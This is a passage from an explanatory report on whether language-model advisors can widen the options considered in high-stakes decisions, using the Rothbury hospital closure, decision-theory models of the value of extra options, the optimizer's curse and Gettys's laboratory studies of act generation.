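# Can AI advisors widen the set of options considered in high-stakes decisions?

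## What it means to widen a set of options

Option generation is the part of decision making in which someone thinks up courses of action, rather than evaluating or ranking them. Researchers have studied it far less than they have studied choice. It now matters in practice because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can list options for almost any decision in a few seconds. A language model acts as an AI advisor when it helps with a decision that remains someone else's. It can rank the options a person already has or add new ones. It is hard to establish whether the options it adds are good, partly because people mean several things by a "wider" set of options.

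A small hospital in the north of England gives a concrete case. In September 2016 the National Health Service (NHS) trust that runs Rothbury Community Hospital, in rural Northumberland, stopped admitting patients to its inpatient ward. The ward had 12 beds, and over the previous year about half of them had stood empty. The local commissioners, the public body that buys health care for the county, had to decide what to do next. The Independent Reconfiguration Panel's *IRP advice to the Secretary of State on Rothbury Community Hospital* (2018) lists the five options they drew up that winter:

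- reopen the 12 beds as before
- share the beds between health and social care
- turn them into long-term nursing or residential care beds
- close them for good
- close them and organise the remaining services around a new health and wellbeing centre on the site

The commissioners then consulted the public only on the last of these. Residents could read about the other four, but the question they had to answer was in effect yes or no. A yes-or-no question hides options because "no" sounds like a single course of action but covers every alternative. At Rothbury, "no" could have meant the old ward, shared beds or a care home. Campaigners who opposed the closure had to write their own alternative, a reopened ward with a wellbeing centre beside it. The business scholar Chip Heath, in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013), describes a manager who asks whether to fire an underperforming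 worker, as if firing or not firing were the only options.

### Options, objectives and the problem

An option, which decision analysts also call an alternative, is a course of action the decision maker could take. The option set is all the options under consideration when the decision is made. When the commissioners met to decide in September 2017, they had three options: reopen the ward, reopen it and add the centre, or close it and add the centre.

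In *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) define options more psychologically, as "representations of candidates for goal-directed action". An option is then a thought in somebody's mind, and it may be infeasible. Their example is a plan to see a painting tomorrow at a museum that, unknown to the planner, will be closed. A feasible action is also not an option until someone considers it as a candidate, so a suggestion in an AI model's answer becomes an option in their sense only when the reader starts to consider it.

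An objective is something the decision maker wants to achieve, and by which she judges options. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney, in *Value-Focused Thinking*, separates fundamental objectives, which matter for their own sake in the decision at hand, from means objectives, which matter only because they serve fundamental ones. At Rothbury, "keep frail patients well" and "spare families long journeys" look fundamental, while "keep 12 beds open" looks like a means. The distinction can be hard to draw. Local people's main concern was the hospital's long-term future, which is a means if they value the hospital for its care and fundamental if they value having it there. The distinction matters because anyone who treats the 12 beds as fundamental rules out a home-nursing team before anyone has suggested it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising spending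 proposals, likewise recommends objectives that name an outcome, such as better transport connections, over objectives that name an output, such as a road. Several outputs can usually deliver the same outcome.

Problem formulation, which means deciding what the problem is and what causes it, comes earlier still and limits the kinds of option that come to mind. If the problem is underused beds, people think of filling, sharing or closing them. If it is frail old people living a long way from a hospital, they may think of transport and visiting nurses. A third possible formulation was the split of money between the commissioners and the trust. The commissioners expected to overspend by £17.3 million that year while the trust forecast a surplus of £16.7 million, and the Independent Reconfiguration Panel remarked that the two figures nearly matched. Someone who took that split as the problem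 might not have started with beds, but none of the five options addressed it.

In *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (1983), the psychologist Charles Gettys proposed that formulation has this effect because decision makers build a mental model of what causes what, then draw possible actions from it, including actions that worked on similar problems before. His experiments found that people miss most of the good actions open to them, and he thought problem definition was perhaps the most important step before a decision. His laboratory had done only one study of problem definition, so this part of his account rests more on theory than on evidence.

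### Ranking and generating

Ranking begins with a finished list, and most of decision theory is about ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the standard machinery. Preferences are comparisons between the members of a set of options. To evaluate an option *f*, the decision maker takes each state *s* the world might be in, multiplies the utility of what *f* would bring about in that state by the probability of the state, and adds up the results:

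U(*f*) = Σ u(*f*(*s*)) · P(*s*)

She should prefer the option with the highest total. The formula needs *f* before it can start.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the best-known version, includes every conceivable act, but it generates them all from states and outcomes someone has already written down. It defines an act as any assignment of outcomes to states. With two states (rain, no rain) and three outcomes (a very comfortable stroll, a comfortable one, a miserable wet one), there are 3² = 9 acts. Two of them are recognisable as walking with an umbrella and walking without one. Another, which nobody could choose, yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Although the set of acts can be enormous, it doesn't help a commissioner who has never thought of a care home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this kind of unawareness as a challenge to every existing normative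 theory of choice.

Gettys thought theorists took the option set as given because modern decision theory grew out of economics in the 1940s, when psychologists had little to offer on how people structure problems. A more defensible reason is that theorists can prove theorems about a fixed set but can say very little in general about options nobody has thought of. As a result, "optimal" always means optimal within a model, and a model can leave out the best option. *Options as mentalia* (2026) still describes philosophical work on where decision sets come from as scarce.

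Practitioners have the same habit. HM Treasury treats generating a longlist of options, cutting it down, and costing the shortlist in detail as separate steps, and warns that officials are often tempted to go straight to the costing. *Stop Jumping to Solutions!*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article on strategic decisions, reports that most senior executives choose well when the options are predefined and the objectives are clear, but settle quickly on a couple of options when the decision is complex. This is an impression its writers formed while working with senior executives, though it agrees with the Treasury's warning.

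Keeney's remedy, value-focused thinking, reverses the usual order by having the decision maker state her objectives first and use them to create options. She writes a wish list, then tries to double its length, because by Keeney's account people typically list only half of the values relevant to an important decision, and those they miss matter about as much as those they name. She asks why she cares about each item, which separates means from fundamental objectives. Then, for each objective, she asks what would improve it alone and builds options from the answers. "Spare families long journeys" might suggest a minibus or a few beds in a nearer care home. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, Keeney applies the idea to air-pollution standards. People who draft them usually think in parts per million, while those affected would also raise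 health, visibility and jobs. An AI advisor could help by proposing objectives or options.

### Five meanings of "wider"

Widening a set of options most simply means adding more options. Their number depends on how finely they are described. Kalis and colleagues point out that options form a hierarchy, so renting a cottage can count as one option or as a separate option for each country with cottages. HM Treasury's recommended method shows how fast the number can grow. Officials break a proposal into five categories (scope, solution, delivery, implementation and funding), list choices within each, and recombine them. The worked example is a programme of roads between five cities, with 4, 4, 3, 3 and 4 choices besides current arrangements. That makes 576 complete options, all of them road schemes because the brief was for roads. Removing the choices the example rejects leaves 36.

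Coverage is the share of the worthwhile options that a list contains. Measuring it requires someone to judge which options are worthwhile, and that judgment will leave out any good option nobody has thought of. Diversity is how much options differ from one another, either within a list or across several people's lists. If ten hospital boards asked the same model for options, each might get a varied list, but the ten lists might be much alike. Language models are prone to this similarity across lists. Novelty is how far an option departs from what a stated comparison group has already proposed. A useful option need not be novel. The last measure is the value of the best option on the list, which matters because, as Keeney argues, the choice can be no better than the best alternative considered.

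These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a starting list might have three options: reopen the 12 beds, close them, or share them with social care. Suppose, for illustration, that four options deserve serious study: shared beds, care-home beds, a wellbeing centre in place of the ward, and a home-nursing team. Suppose also that shared beds score 6 out of 10, care-home beds 7, closing the ward or reopening it at any size 4, and a hotel 1. The starting list then includes one of the four options worth studying, and its best option scores 6. Novelty is measured against the commissioners' five published options.

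| Change to the starting list | Number | Coverage | Diversity | Novelty | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add reopening with 10, 8 or 6 beds | 3 → 6 | stays at 1/4 | falls | barely rises | stays at 6 |
| Replace shared beds with selling the site for a hotel | stays at 3 | 1/4 → 0 | rises | rises | 6 → 4 |
| Replace closure with care-home beds | stays at 3 | 1/4 → 2/4 | falls | stays at nil | 6 → 7 |

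For a person making a single decision, the last column usually matters most. It is also the hardest to observe, since a researcher would need to know how each option would have turned out. Most studies therefore measure one or more of the other four, and a gain in any of them is only indirect evidence that the best option in the set has improved.

### From suggestion to execution

Before an option makes any difference, someone has to suggest it; the decision maker has to notice it, judge it feasible, compare it with the others and choose it; and then someone has to carry it out.

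At Rothbury, the options of shared beds and care-home beds had passed the early steps by January 2017 and were on the commissioners' own list. Yet neither was among the three courses the commissioners compared that September, when they voted unanimously for closure and the wellbeing centre. The campaigners' combination was compared but not chosen. County councillors referred the decision to the health secretary. By the time the Independent Reconfiguration Panel gave its advice in June 2018, the ward had been shut for about 20 months, and the time taken by the dispute had made reopening less feasible. The Panel criticised the consultation but thought it unrealistic to reopen the ward so late.

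In April 2022, Northumbria Healthcare (2022), the trust that runs the hospital, reported that the commissioners had approved a different model. A December notice from Northumbria Healthcare (2022) gave January 10, 2023 as the opening date for a residential care home with flexible NHS beds in the old ward. This was close to a blend of the two options that had dropped out six years earlier. It may not have been a good option in 2017, because the later scheme relied on a partnership with a private care company, which the trust announced only in 2022, and it is unclear whether any such partner was available before. But an AI advisor that proposed shared beds in early 2017 would have added nothing, because the commissioners had already written the idea down. If they needed help, it was with keeping the idea under consideration long enough to compare it with the others.

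Studies of AI advice differ in which of these steps they can measure. Researchers who score a model's list against a list from experts observe only suggestion. In blind comparisons, judges also rate the feasibility or quality of proposals without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them, but the judges will not bear the consequences. Randomised trials that give some participants AI help can also measure noticing, since participants either take up or ignore what the model offers, and some trials record a choice as well. Experiments on persuasion and advice focus on comparison and choice. Case records cover decisions through to execution but are weak on suggestion, because meeting minutes seldom mention options that nobody raised.

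### How a language model produces a list

Kolodny (2013), in *Option generation in decision-making research*, objected that Kalis and colleagues had defined option generation without explaining how options come about, and asked for computational models of how people generate them. Engineers know at least the outline of how language models do so.

A language model takes in the text so far, divided into words and parts of words called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. If a user describes a half-empty ward and asks for options, the first item is probably more likely to begin with "Close" or "Convert" than with "Auction". A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws unlikely tokens. If the model gives token *i* a score *z*ᵢ,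 its probability is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, the odds are about 7.4 to 1 at a temperature of 1 and about 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 2. A higher temperature therefore makes the output more varied, though the added variety may be in the ideas or only in the wording.

When a model lists options, it predicts each one from the text so far, including the options already listed, so it can avoid repeating itself within a list. A new conversation with the same question starts again from the same probabilities. Many recent models also reason at length in writing before they answer, and can draft, criticise and drop options as they do so. They still produce this reasoning token by token, but the list the user sees is a selection from the options they drafted.

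A model trained only to predict text continues its input in any plausible way, so it might follow a question with three more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers collect preferences among several answers, from people or from other models standing in for people, and adjust the model to make answers of the preferred sort more likely. For some tasks they can instead use a program or proof checker that scores proposals without human judgement. No such scorer exists for decisions like what to do with a hospital ward, so training on those questions mostly rewards what looks sensible to a reader at the time. This probably puts an odd-looking option at a disadvantage even when it would work.

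The user's wording also affects which options the model offers. A commissioner who asks whether to close a hospital ward will tend to get arguments for and against closing it, perhaps with some alternatives at the end. If she instead describes the patients, their journeys and the budget, and asks what could be done, she gives the model a more open question. She can also ask it for other ways to state the problem before it lists any options.

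## What an extra option is worth in theory

The simplest way to value an extra option is to treat options as random draws. Suppose the values of the options someone might think of follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that about one in six scores above 1 and about one in 44 scores above 2. Suppose also that the draws are independent and that the decision maker can tell exactly how good each option is. She will take the best one, so her list is worth the expected value of its highest draw.

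### The best of *n*

Let F(*v*) be the probability that a single option scores *v* or less, and f(*v*) the height of the bell curve at *v*. The best of *n* options scores *v* or less only if all of them do, which has probability F(*v*)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the best score, and averaging over that density gives its expected value:

m(*n*) = ∫ *v* · *n* F(*v*)ⁿ⁻¹ f(*v*) d*v*

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim gives this derivation in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The integral has no simple general formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page of statistical code, lists its numerical values for *n* up to 200.

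| Options on the list | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the best | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 | 2.51 | 2.75 |

For any other normal distribution, the expected score of the best option is the standard normal value times the standard deviation, plus the mean. If options for a hospital ward average 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the best of five scores about 6.7 on average, and the best of fifty about 8.4.

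Returns diminish quickly. Going from two options to five adds 0.60, while going from 50 to 100 adds 0.26. A new option helps only if it beats everything already on the list. The sixth option has a 1 in 6 chance of doing so, and its average margin when it does is 0.63. For the fifty-first, the chance is 1 in 51 and the average margin is 0.39.

An extra option is also worth less to someone who already has a good one. If her best option so far scores *b*, one more random option adds on average

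g(*b*) = f(*b*) − *b* · (1 − F(*b*))

This is 0.40 when *b* is 0, 0.08 when *b* is 1 and 0.008 when *b* is 2. An AI advisor can therefore help someone much more when their existing options are all mediocre.

How fast returns diminish depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how common very good options are. The exponential distribution has a fatter upper tail than the normal. When it is shifted to have the same mean and standard deviation, the best of five options averages 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and the best of fifty averages 3.50. The extra 45 options therefore add 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 under the normal distribution. Long lists are probably worth most where a few options are far better than the rest, as with research projects or start-ups. Nobody knows the shape of the tail for a single decision about a hospital ward.

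### Similar options

Options on one list often share a premise. Five ways of filling a half-empty ward all depend on there being patients to fill it, and if there are none, all five fail together. To represent this, split each option's value into a part that all the options share and a part of its own:

value = √ρ · shared part + √(1−ρ) · own part

Both parts are standard normal, and ρ is the correlation between any two options' values. The shared part is the same for every option, so choosing among them can't improve it. The best option is the one with the largest own part, and since the shared part averages zero, the expected value of the best option is √(1−ρ) · m(*n*).

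At ρ = 0.75 the multiplier is one half. Fifty such options are worth 1.12, slightly less than five independent ones (1.16), and 200 are worth about as much as seven independent ones. This matters for AI advisors because language models tend to repeat themselves when they produce many suggestions.

The best of 50 options is better on average if the options come from two families with unrelated premises, such as 25 ways to fill the beds and 25 ways to bring care to people's homes. With ρ = 0.75 within each family and no correlation between them, the expected best rises from 1.12 for a single family to about 1.5. Doubling the single family to 100 options would raise it only to 1.25. On this model, a second formulation of the problem therefore adds more value than 50 more answers to the first.

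### Imperfect judgement

In practice the decision maker sees only estimates of value. Suppose her estimates correlate with the true values at *r*, with both measured in standard deviations from their means. An option that she estimates at *e* then has a true value of *r* · *e* on average. She picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages m(*n*), so the option's true value averages *r* · m(*n*).

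Someone who judges 50 options at *r* = 0.3 gets 0.67, while someone who judges five at *r* = 0.8 gets 0.93. The poorer judge would need about 600 options to catch up through a longer list alone. Raising her *r* from 0.3 to 0.6 would double what she gets from any list, whereas doubling her list from 50 to 100 would add about 12%. If she has a language model judge the options, the relevant *r* is the model's.

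When judgement is imperfect, similarity among the options both reduces how much better the best one is and makes it harder to identify. If a judge's estimates correlate 0.8 with true values across options in general, that correlation falls to 0.55 within a list of fifty options at ρ = 0.75, because the options differ less but her errors are the same size. On average, the option she picks is about 0.62 standard deviations better than a typical option, compared with 0.93 if she had chosen from five independent options.

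### When more options do harm

Adding options never lowers the expected result in these formulas, because the new options are as good on average as the old ones and no harder to judge. Neither condition holds when someone adds many weak suggestions to a list with one well-understood option.

Suppose the known option is worth 1, and an advisor adds twenty options that are worth nothing. The decision maker estimates the value of each new option with an error whose standard deviation is 1, and she takes her estimates at face value. She keeps the known option only if all twenty errors are below 1. Each is below 1 with probability 0.841, and 0.841²⁰ is about 0.03, so she picks a worthless option about 97% of the time. With one worthless addition she would do so 16% of the time, and with five, 58%. Adding the twenty options cuts her average result from 1 to about 0.03, yet she expects nearly twice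 what the known option is worth, because the highest of her twenty estimates averages 1.87.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the second effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. Even if every estimate is right on average, the chosen option's estimate is too high on average, because a high estimate makes an option more likely to be chosen. In Ben-Haim's version of the proof, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's true value. The chosen option's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's does, and the best option's excess averages zero.

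In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, the options have equal value and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The expected disappointment is 0.85 with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. These figures follow the same m(*n*) as the best-of-*n* calculation because both take a maximum, but here the error in the winning estimate grows with the number of options.

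Disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected table for three options, when neighbouring options lie one standard deviation of error apart, the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the value of her pick by 0.54. The 2006 paper had put that overestimate at 0.22 because of a fault in the simulation. Errors that the estimates share also reduce the curse. For example, a wrong forecast of patient numbers that inflates every estimate equally doesn't favour any option.

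The winner's curse in auctions works similarly, because the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of the evidence. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. In experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some of the profit that theory predicted, while groups of six or seven lost money.

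According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the curse makes the estimate of what a choice will bring too optimistic. That alone does not lead to a bad choice, because if all the options come from the same source and are equally hard to judge, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The choice itself goes wrong when some options are harder to judge than others, as in the example of the twenty worthless additions. *Decision System Engineering* describes the same effect in selection between groups of candidates, where a fixed cutoff on raw scores admits too many candidates from the group with noisier scores, and the ones it admits from that group are worse.

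### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a view of how good such options usually are. If options of a given kind have mean μ and variance τ², and the error in estimating them has variance σ², the adjusted estimate is

μ + *k* · (estimate − μ), where *k* = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The decision maker then picks the option with the highest adjusted estimate. The factor *k* equals *r*², where *r* is the correlation between her estimates and the true values. At *r* = 0.3 she should move only 9% of the way from the average towards her own estimate, and at *r* = 0.8 she should move 64% of the way.

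How well this works depends on the prior. In the example with twenty worthless additions, suppose the decision maker believes the values of such additions average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then *k* is 0.2, an addition needs a raw estimate above 5 to beat the known option, and she almost never picks a worthless one. If she believes the standard deviation is 1, she only halves each estimate and still picks a worthless option 37% of the time.

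A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that recommends shrinking estimates toward a prior, gives an example where shrinking changes the choice. One box is labeled 50 coins, accurate to within a coin or so. Nine others have labels that could be off by up to 19 coins either way, and the highest is 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 is the better choice. Other commenters ask where the prior should come from, and Ben-Haim raises the same problem.

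Some organisations can estimate the prior from their own records. Meta runs randomised tests of changes to its products, and *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the prior from the company's data and reports less bias than with existing methods. A hospital board has no such archive, but it could look up how past proposals of the same kind turned out. It could also reasonably apply a stronger discount to suggestions it knows little about.

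Ben-Haim also describes an approach that needs no prior, though the decision maker must set a minimum acceptable result. She then picks the option that would still meet that minimum under the largest error. Each option's score is its estimate minus the minimum, divided by the likely size of the error. With a minimum of 0.8, a well-understood option estimated at 1 with a likely error of 0.1 scores 2. A new option estimated at 1.9 with a likely error of 1 scores 1.1, so she picks the well-understood one.

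### Stopping at good enough

The idea of choosing something good enough goes back to the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. His paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* separates the options open to a person from the smaller set she considers, and proposes that people often examine options one at a time and take the first satisfactory one. Simon later called this satisficing. His example is a house seller who must accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives. The standard for "satisfactory", which he calls the aspiration level, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. People may also widen the search if nothing satisfies them. Simon observed this informally. When he gave students and friends a problem with a fixed set of risky choices, they were very reluctant to stay within the set and tried to invent safer ones.

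Satisficing can do nearly as well as a longer search. In the random-draw model with perfect judgement, someone who stops at the first option above 1 checks 6.3 options on average and ends up with an average value of 1.53, while someone who checks ten and takes the best averages 1.54. But a satisficer never sees the options after the one she accepts, so the order in which an AI advisor presents its suggestions can determine which one she chooses. If Simon was right about how aspirations adjust, a plentiful supply of decent suggestions should also raise hers.

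The economist Martin Weitzman treated stopping as a problem of cost. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), Pandora faces a row of closed boxes, each with an uncertain reward and a fee for opening it. She can open as many as she likes, in any order, but keeps only the best reward. Weitzman gives each box a reservation price *z*, the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. If opening takes no time, *z* solves

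fee = expected value of max(reward − *z*, 0)

She should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop once the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. This rule gives the best order using only one number per box, however many boxes there are.

The rule favours long shots. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and after one period saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At 10% interest per period, developing alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. But the firm should start with omega, because that plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the firm can stop searching, whereas if alpha saves only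 55, the firm would go on to develop omega anyway. An odd suggestion can therefore be worth investigating early even if it will probably fail, provided that investigating it doesn't take too much time or money.

### Cheap suggestions and expensive checks

A language model makes options easier to suggest, but checking them may take as much work as before. A board considering a care home, for example, still has to survey the building, talk to providers and work out staffing costs. Weitzman's rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the supply of options is unlimited, their values are standard normal draws, and each option has a cost to think up and a cost to check, both in the same units as its value. Every option then has the same reservation price, and the searcher stops at the first one whose value exceeds it. The reservation price is the value of *z* at which g(*z*), the expected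 gain from one more option, equals the combined cost of thinking up and checking that option.

| Cost of thinking up an option | Cost of checking it | Stops at a value above | Options checked on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 5.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.94 | 38 |

The stopping value also equals the value of the whole search minus the effort it takes. If thinking up options was half of that effort, suggestions that take no effort to get raise the value from 0.49 to 0.90, and the searcher checks about two more options. If checking was nearly all of the effort, such suggestions make little difference. A list of fifty options becomes useful when most of them can be checked with almost no effort, for example by an automatic scorer. Most high-stakes decisions have no such scorer, so in theory the searcher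 should check only a handful of options, however many the model can produce.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon objects to this kind of calculation because people facing complex decisions cannot estimate what further search would cost or bring. They can stop without those estimates by setting an aspiration level and taking the first option that meets it. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, partly answers him by showing that a reservation-price rule remains optimal for many searchers who learn how good the options are as they go. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, lets the searcher take a box without opening it, which is closer to how people often act on advice. The best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop can then differ from those in Weitzman's model.

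### Where real decisions depart from the theory

Weitzman lists many of his model's unrealistic assumptions, and several matter for AI advice. In the model, the boxes' rewards are independent, but checking one way of filling a ward reveals something about the others. He thinks that, other things being equal, it would be better to open a box whose contents reveal a lot about other boxes, but he finds no simple rule for doing so. Pandora also opens one box at a time and has no deadline, while a board may have to study three options at once and decide by September.

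The formulas for similarity and judgement assume that ρ and *r* stay fixed as the list grows. But a tired reader may judge the fortieth option less carefully than the fourth, and long lists can put people off choosing at all. If a judge's correlation falls from 0.6 with ten options to 0.4 with fifty, *r* · m(*n*) falls from 0.92 to 0.90, so the extra forty options don't help her. The random-draw model also assumes that later suggestions are no worse than the first ones, but people and models may well offer their better ideas early.

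The largest departure from best-of-*n* is that options can be combined. Best-of-*n* assumes that choosing one option means giving up the rest. At Rothbury, however, the campaigners combined a reopened ward with a wellbeing centre, and the scheme that eventually opened put flexible NHS beds inside a care home. At the opposite extreme from best-of-*n*, every option is compatible with every other and their values add up. The decision maker then adopts every option worth more than nothing, and each suggestion adds 0.40 on average. Ten suggestions are worth 3.99 instead of 1.54, and the hundredth adds as much as the first. Budgets and conflicts between options put most real decisions between these extremes. A suggestion that would rank last by itself can still supply the missing part of a good plan, and a study that scores options one by one will miss that contribution.

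Values may also change during the search. Simon remarks that a creature doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. A commissioner who reads about a home-nursing team may realise that she cares about sparing patients the journey, which was not one of her original objectives. She would then score the old options differently too.

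## Laboratory studies of the options people miss

An extra option is worth most to someone with a poor list, so it matters how many good options people find without help. To measure this, Gettys and his laboratory at the University of Oklahoma asked students in the early 1980s to act as representatives on the university's parking committee and write down anything that might ease the shortage of spaces on campus. The students had unlimited time, and the experimenters encouraged them to record bad ideas as well as good ones. A second problem was to list ways a Canadian student could find somewhere to live when he had run out of money and credit and US immigration rules barred him from working.

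### The parking problem

Ideas are hard to count because people can vary a single idea endlessly. The researchers therefore pooled all the students' answers and sorted them into a tree. The limbs were broad strategies, such as building new spaces, making better use of the old ones or getting people out of their cars. Each limb divided into branches, such as a high-rise car park, and each branch into minor variations. Other students judged which actions were feasible, and a further group estimated the utility of the feasible ones on a scale where the best action scored 100.

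The researchers scored each participant's actions by ranking them from best to worst, adding up their utilities, and comparing the running total with the running total for the whole tree. Participants got no credit for rewording an idea. The tree was incomplete, because more students would have added more ideas, so the comparison overstates how well every participant did.

The typical student listed 11.2 actions. Only 4.4 of them had positive utility, and about 2.5 scored above 45, a cut-off near the middle of the range. The tree contained 25 actions above that line, so the typical list covered about a tenth of the good options. These were the ten best:

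| Action | Utility | Share of students who listed it |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the campus trolley and bus services | 100 | 7% |
| Build a high-rise car park | 77.5 | 63% |
| Mark out more small-car spaces in student car parks | 60 | 7% |
| Have employees park at one outlying site and take the trolley | 60 | 3% |
| Build car parks around the town and bus students in | 57.5 | 3% |
| Cut the price of permits for people who share cars | 55 | 10% |
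| Advertise the advantages of bicycles and motorcycles | 55 | 7% |
| Offer more afternoon and evening courses | 51 | 10% |
| Give students some of the service-vehicle spaces | 50 | 3% |
| Use spare ground around the fraternities | 50 | 10% |

The average student listed 1.2 of these ten. When only one option can be chosen, a list that omits most of the good ones can still include one nearly as good as the best. Almost two thirds of the students listed the high-rise car park, which was getting a lot of publicity in the student newspaper, and they were only 22.5 points short of the best action in the tree. But a university can improve its buses, repaint its car parks and reprice its permits in the same year, so it loses some benefit with each action left off the list.

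To test whether the students had missed options because they weren't trying, researchers ran a follow-up with three groups. They paid one group up to $1.00 per action, depending on its quality, paid another 50 cents per action regardless of quality, and gave the third no bonus. The students paid for quality did about as well as those with no bonus. Those paid for quantity did slightly better, but the differences were not statistically significant, and everyone still found only two or three good actions.

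The students also had little idea of how much they had missed. When they finished, researchers asked how many good solutions they had yet to think of, and the median answers were between 2.5 and 3. Gettys's explanation is that people judge how many options are left by searching memory for more, so they don't count the ones they fail to find.

A few individuals came close to the pooled total, which is the best answer to the objection that one person will always do poorly against a list pooled from many people. The result also held when the laboratory built the tree by statistical clustering, when subject experts supplied the utilities, and when the problem was that of the penniless Canadian. Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987) later published the work in a journal as *An evaluation of human act generation performance*. However, the participants were students with nothing at stake, and the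 utilities were opinions about what would happen if the university tried each idea.

### Who finds more options

Across these studies the worst participant typically listed two or three actions and the best more than 30. Those who did well were strong in divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. In a standard test of this ability, Alternate Uses, people list as many uses as they can for a household object. Someone who notices that a coat hanger is long, thin, stiff and bendable may think of opening a locked car with it. Gettys distinguished the skill of noticing an object's properties from the skill of thinking of uses once the properties are known. When people had to suggest what an unmarked area on a map might be, those above the median on both skills gave 3.6 good answers per problem, compared with 2.15 for those below the median on both. General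 intelligence and academic achievement were only weakly related to performance.

Engelmann and Gettys (1983) measured the size of this effect incidentally in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, which tested whether experts also miss options. They asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting good graduate students, a subject these participants dealt with daily. Each participant produced an average of 26 distinct actions, about twice as many as undergraduates had produced on other problems.

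To see whether expertise explained this, Engelmann and Gettys gave the Canadian's problem to the same 12 graduate students and to 12 undergraduates, none of whom had any special knowledge of it. Together, the graduate students listed 213 actions and the undergraduates 127. The graduate students reached an average of 5.0 of the six limbs, against 3.2 for the undergraduates. They also scored nearly twice as high on Alternate Uses, with a median of 56.2 against 30.0. Engelmann and Gettys credit the graduate students' success to divergent thinking.

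That may be right, but the graduate students had already spent hours listing actions in the first experiment, so practice could account for some of the gap. The correlations between the test and performance (0.43 and 0.49) combine both groups, so they partly reflect the difference between the groups. The study does not settle whether expertise helps. In the laboratory's other work, where people listed possible explanations rather than actions, car mechanics and university curriculum advisers missed about as much as novices did.

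### Pooled lists and group discussion

If one person finds a tenth of the good options, an obvious remedy is to ask several people. If each student has a 7% chance of listing the best parking action, and the students think independently, ten pooled lists would have about an even chance of including it.

Gettys reports a test of whether the ten should meet, using a task with known answers. Participants saw which courses a student had taken and listed the student's possible majors. The researchers knew the true probability of each major, so they could calculate the chance that a list included the right one. A list of every major with at least a 2% probability would have included it 90.6% of the time.

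| Who made the list | Chance that it included the right major |
|---|---|
| One person | 33.5% |
| Four people in discussion | 42.7% |
| Four people working alone, lists merged afterwards | 54.0% |

Merging four people's knowledge therefore added 20.5 percentage points, and discussion reduced that gain by 11.3 points. The laboratory estimated that four people talking did as well as the merged lists of 1.8 people working alone.

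This task concerned explanations, so the laboratory ran a similar experiment with pairs on the parking problem. Pairs who talked did no better than one person. In another condition, two people in separate rooms saw each other's ideas on a screen as they typed, and each believed the other's ideas came from an experimental artificial intelligence program meant to help. These pairs listed 41% more actions than pairs whose lists the experimenters merged afterwards. But most of the extra actions were small elaborations of the partner's ideas, and the pairs' scores were only 6.9% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. Gettys attributes the harm from discussion to unspecified social factors. Getting absorbed in a partner's ideas can't be the whole explanation, because the pairs at screens did that too without scoring lower than the merged pairs.

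By 1979 the laboratory had also built a primitive machine advisor for the task about majors. People first listed likely majors for each course, and a computer stored the pooled answers. Given a new combination of courses, it displayed the majors that people had listed for enough of those courses. Users saw these majors only after finishing their own lists and could add any of them. The chance that a list included the right major rose from 48% to 57% among students and from 51% to 60% among curriculum advisers. Majors that users thought of and the computer missed contributed less than one percentage point, so the computer's list alone was about as good as the combined list. The computer did well by pooling other people's answers in a narrow task with a fixed set of possible majors.

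### Forgotten objectives

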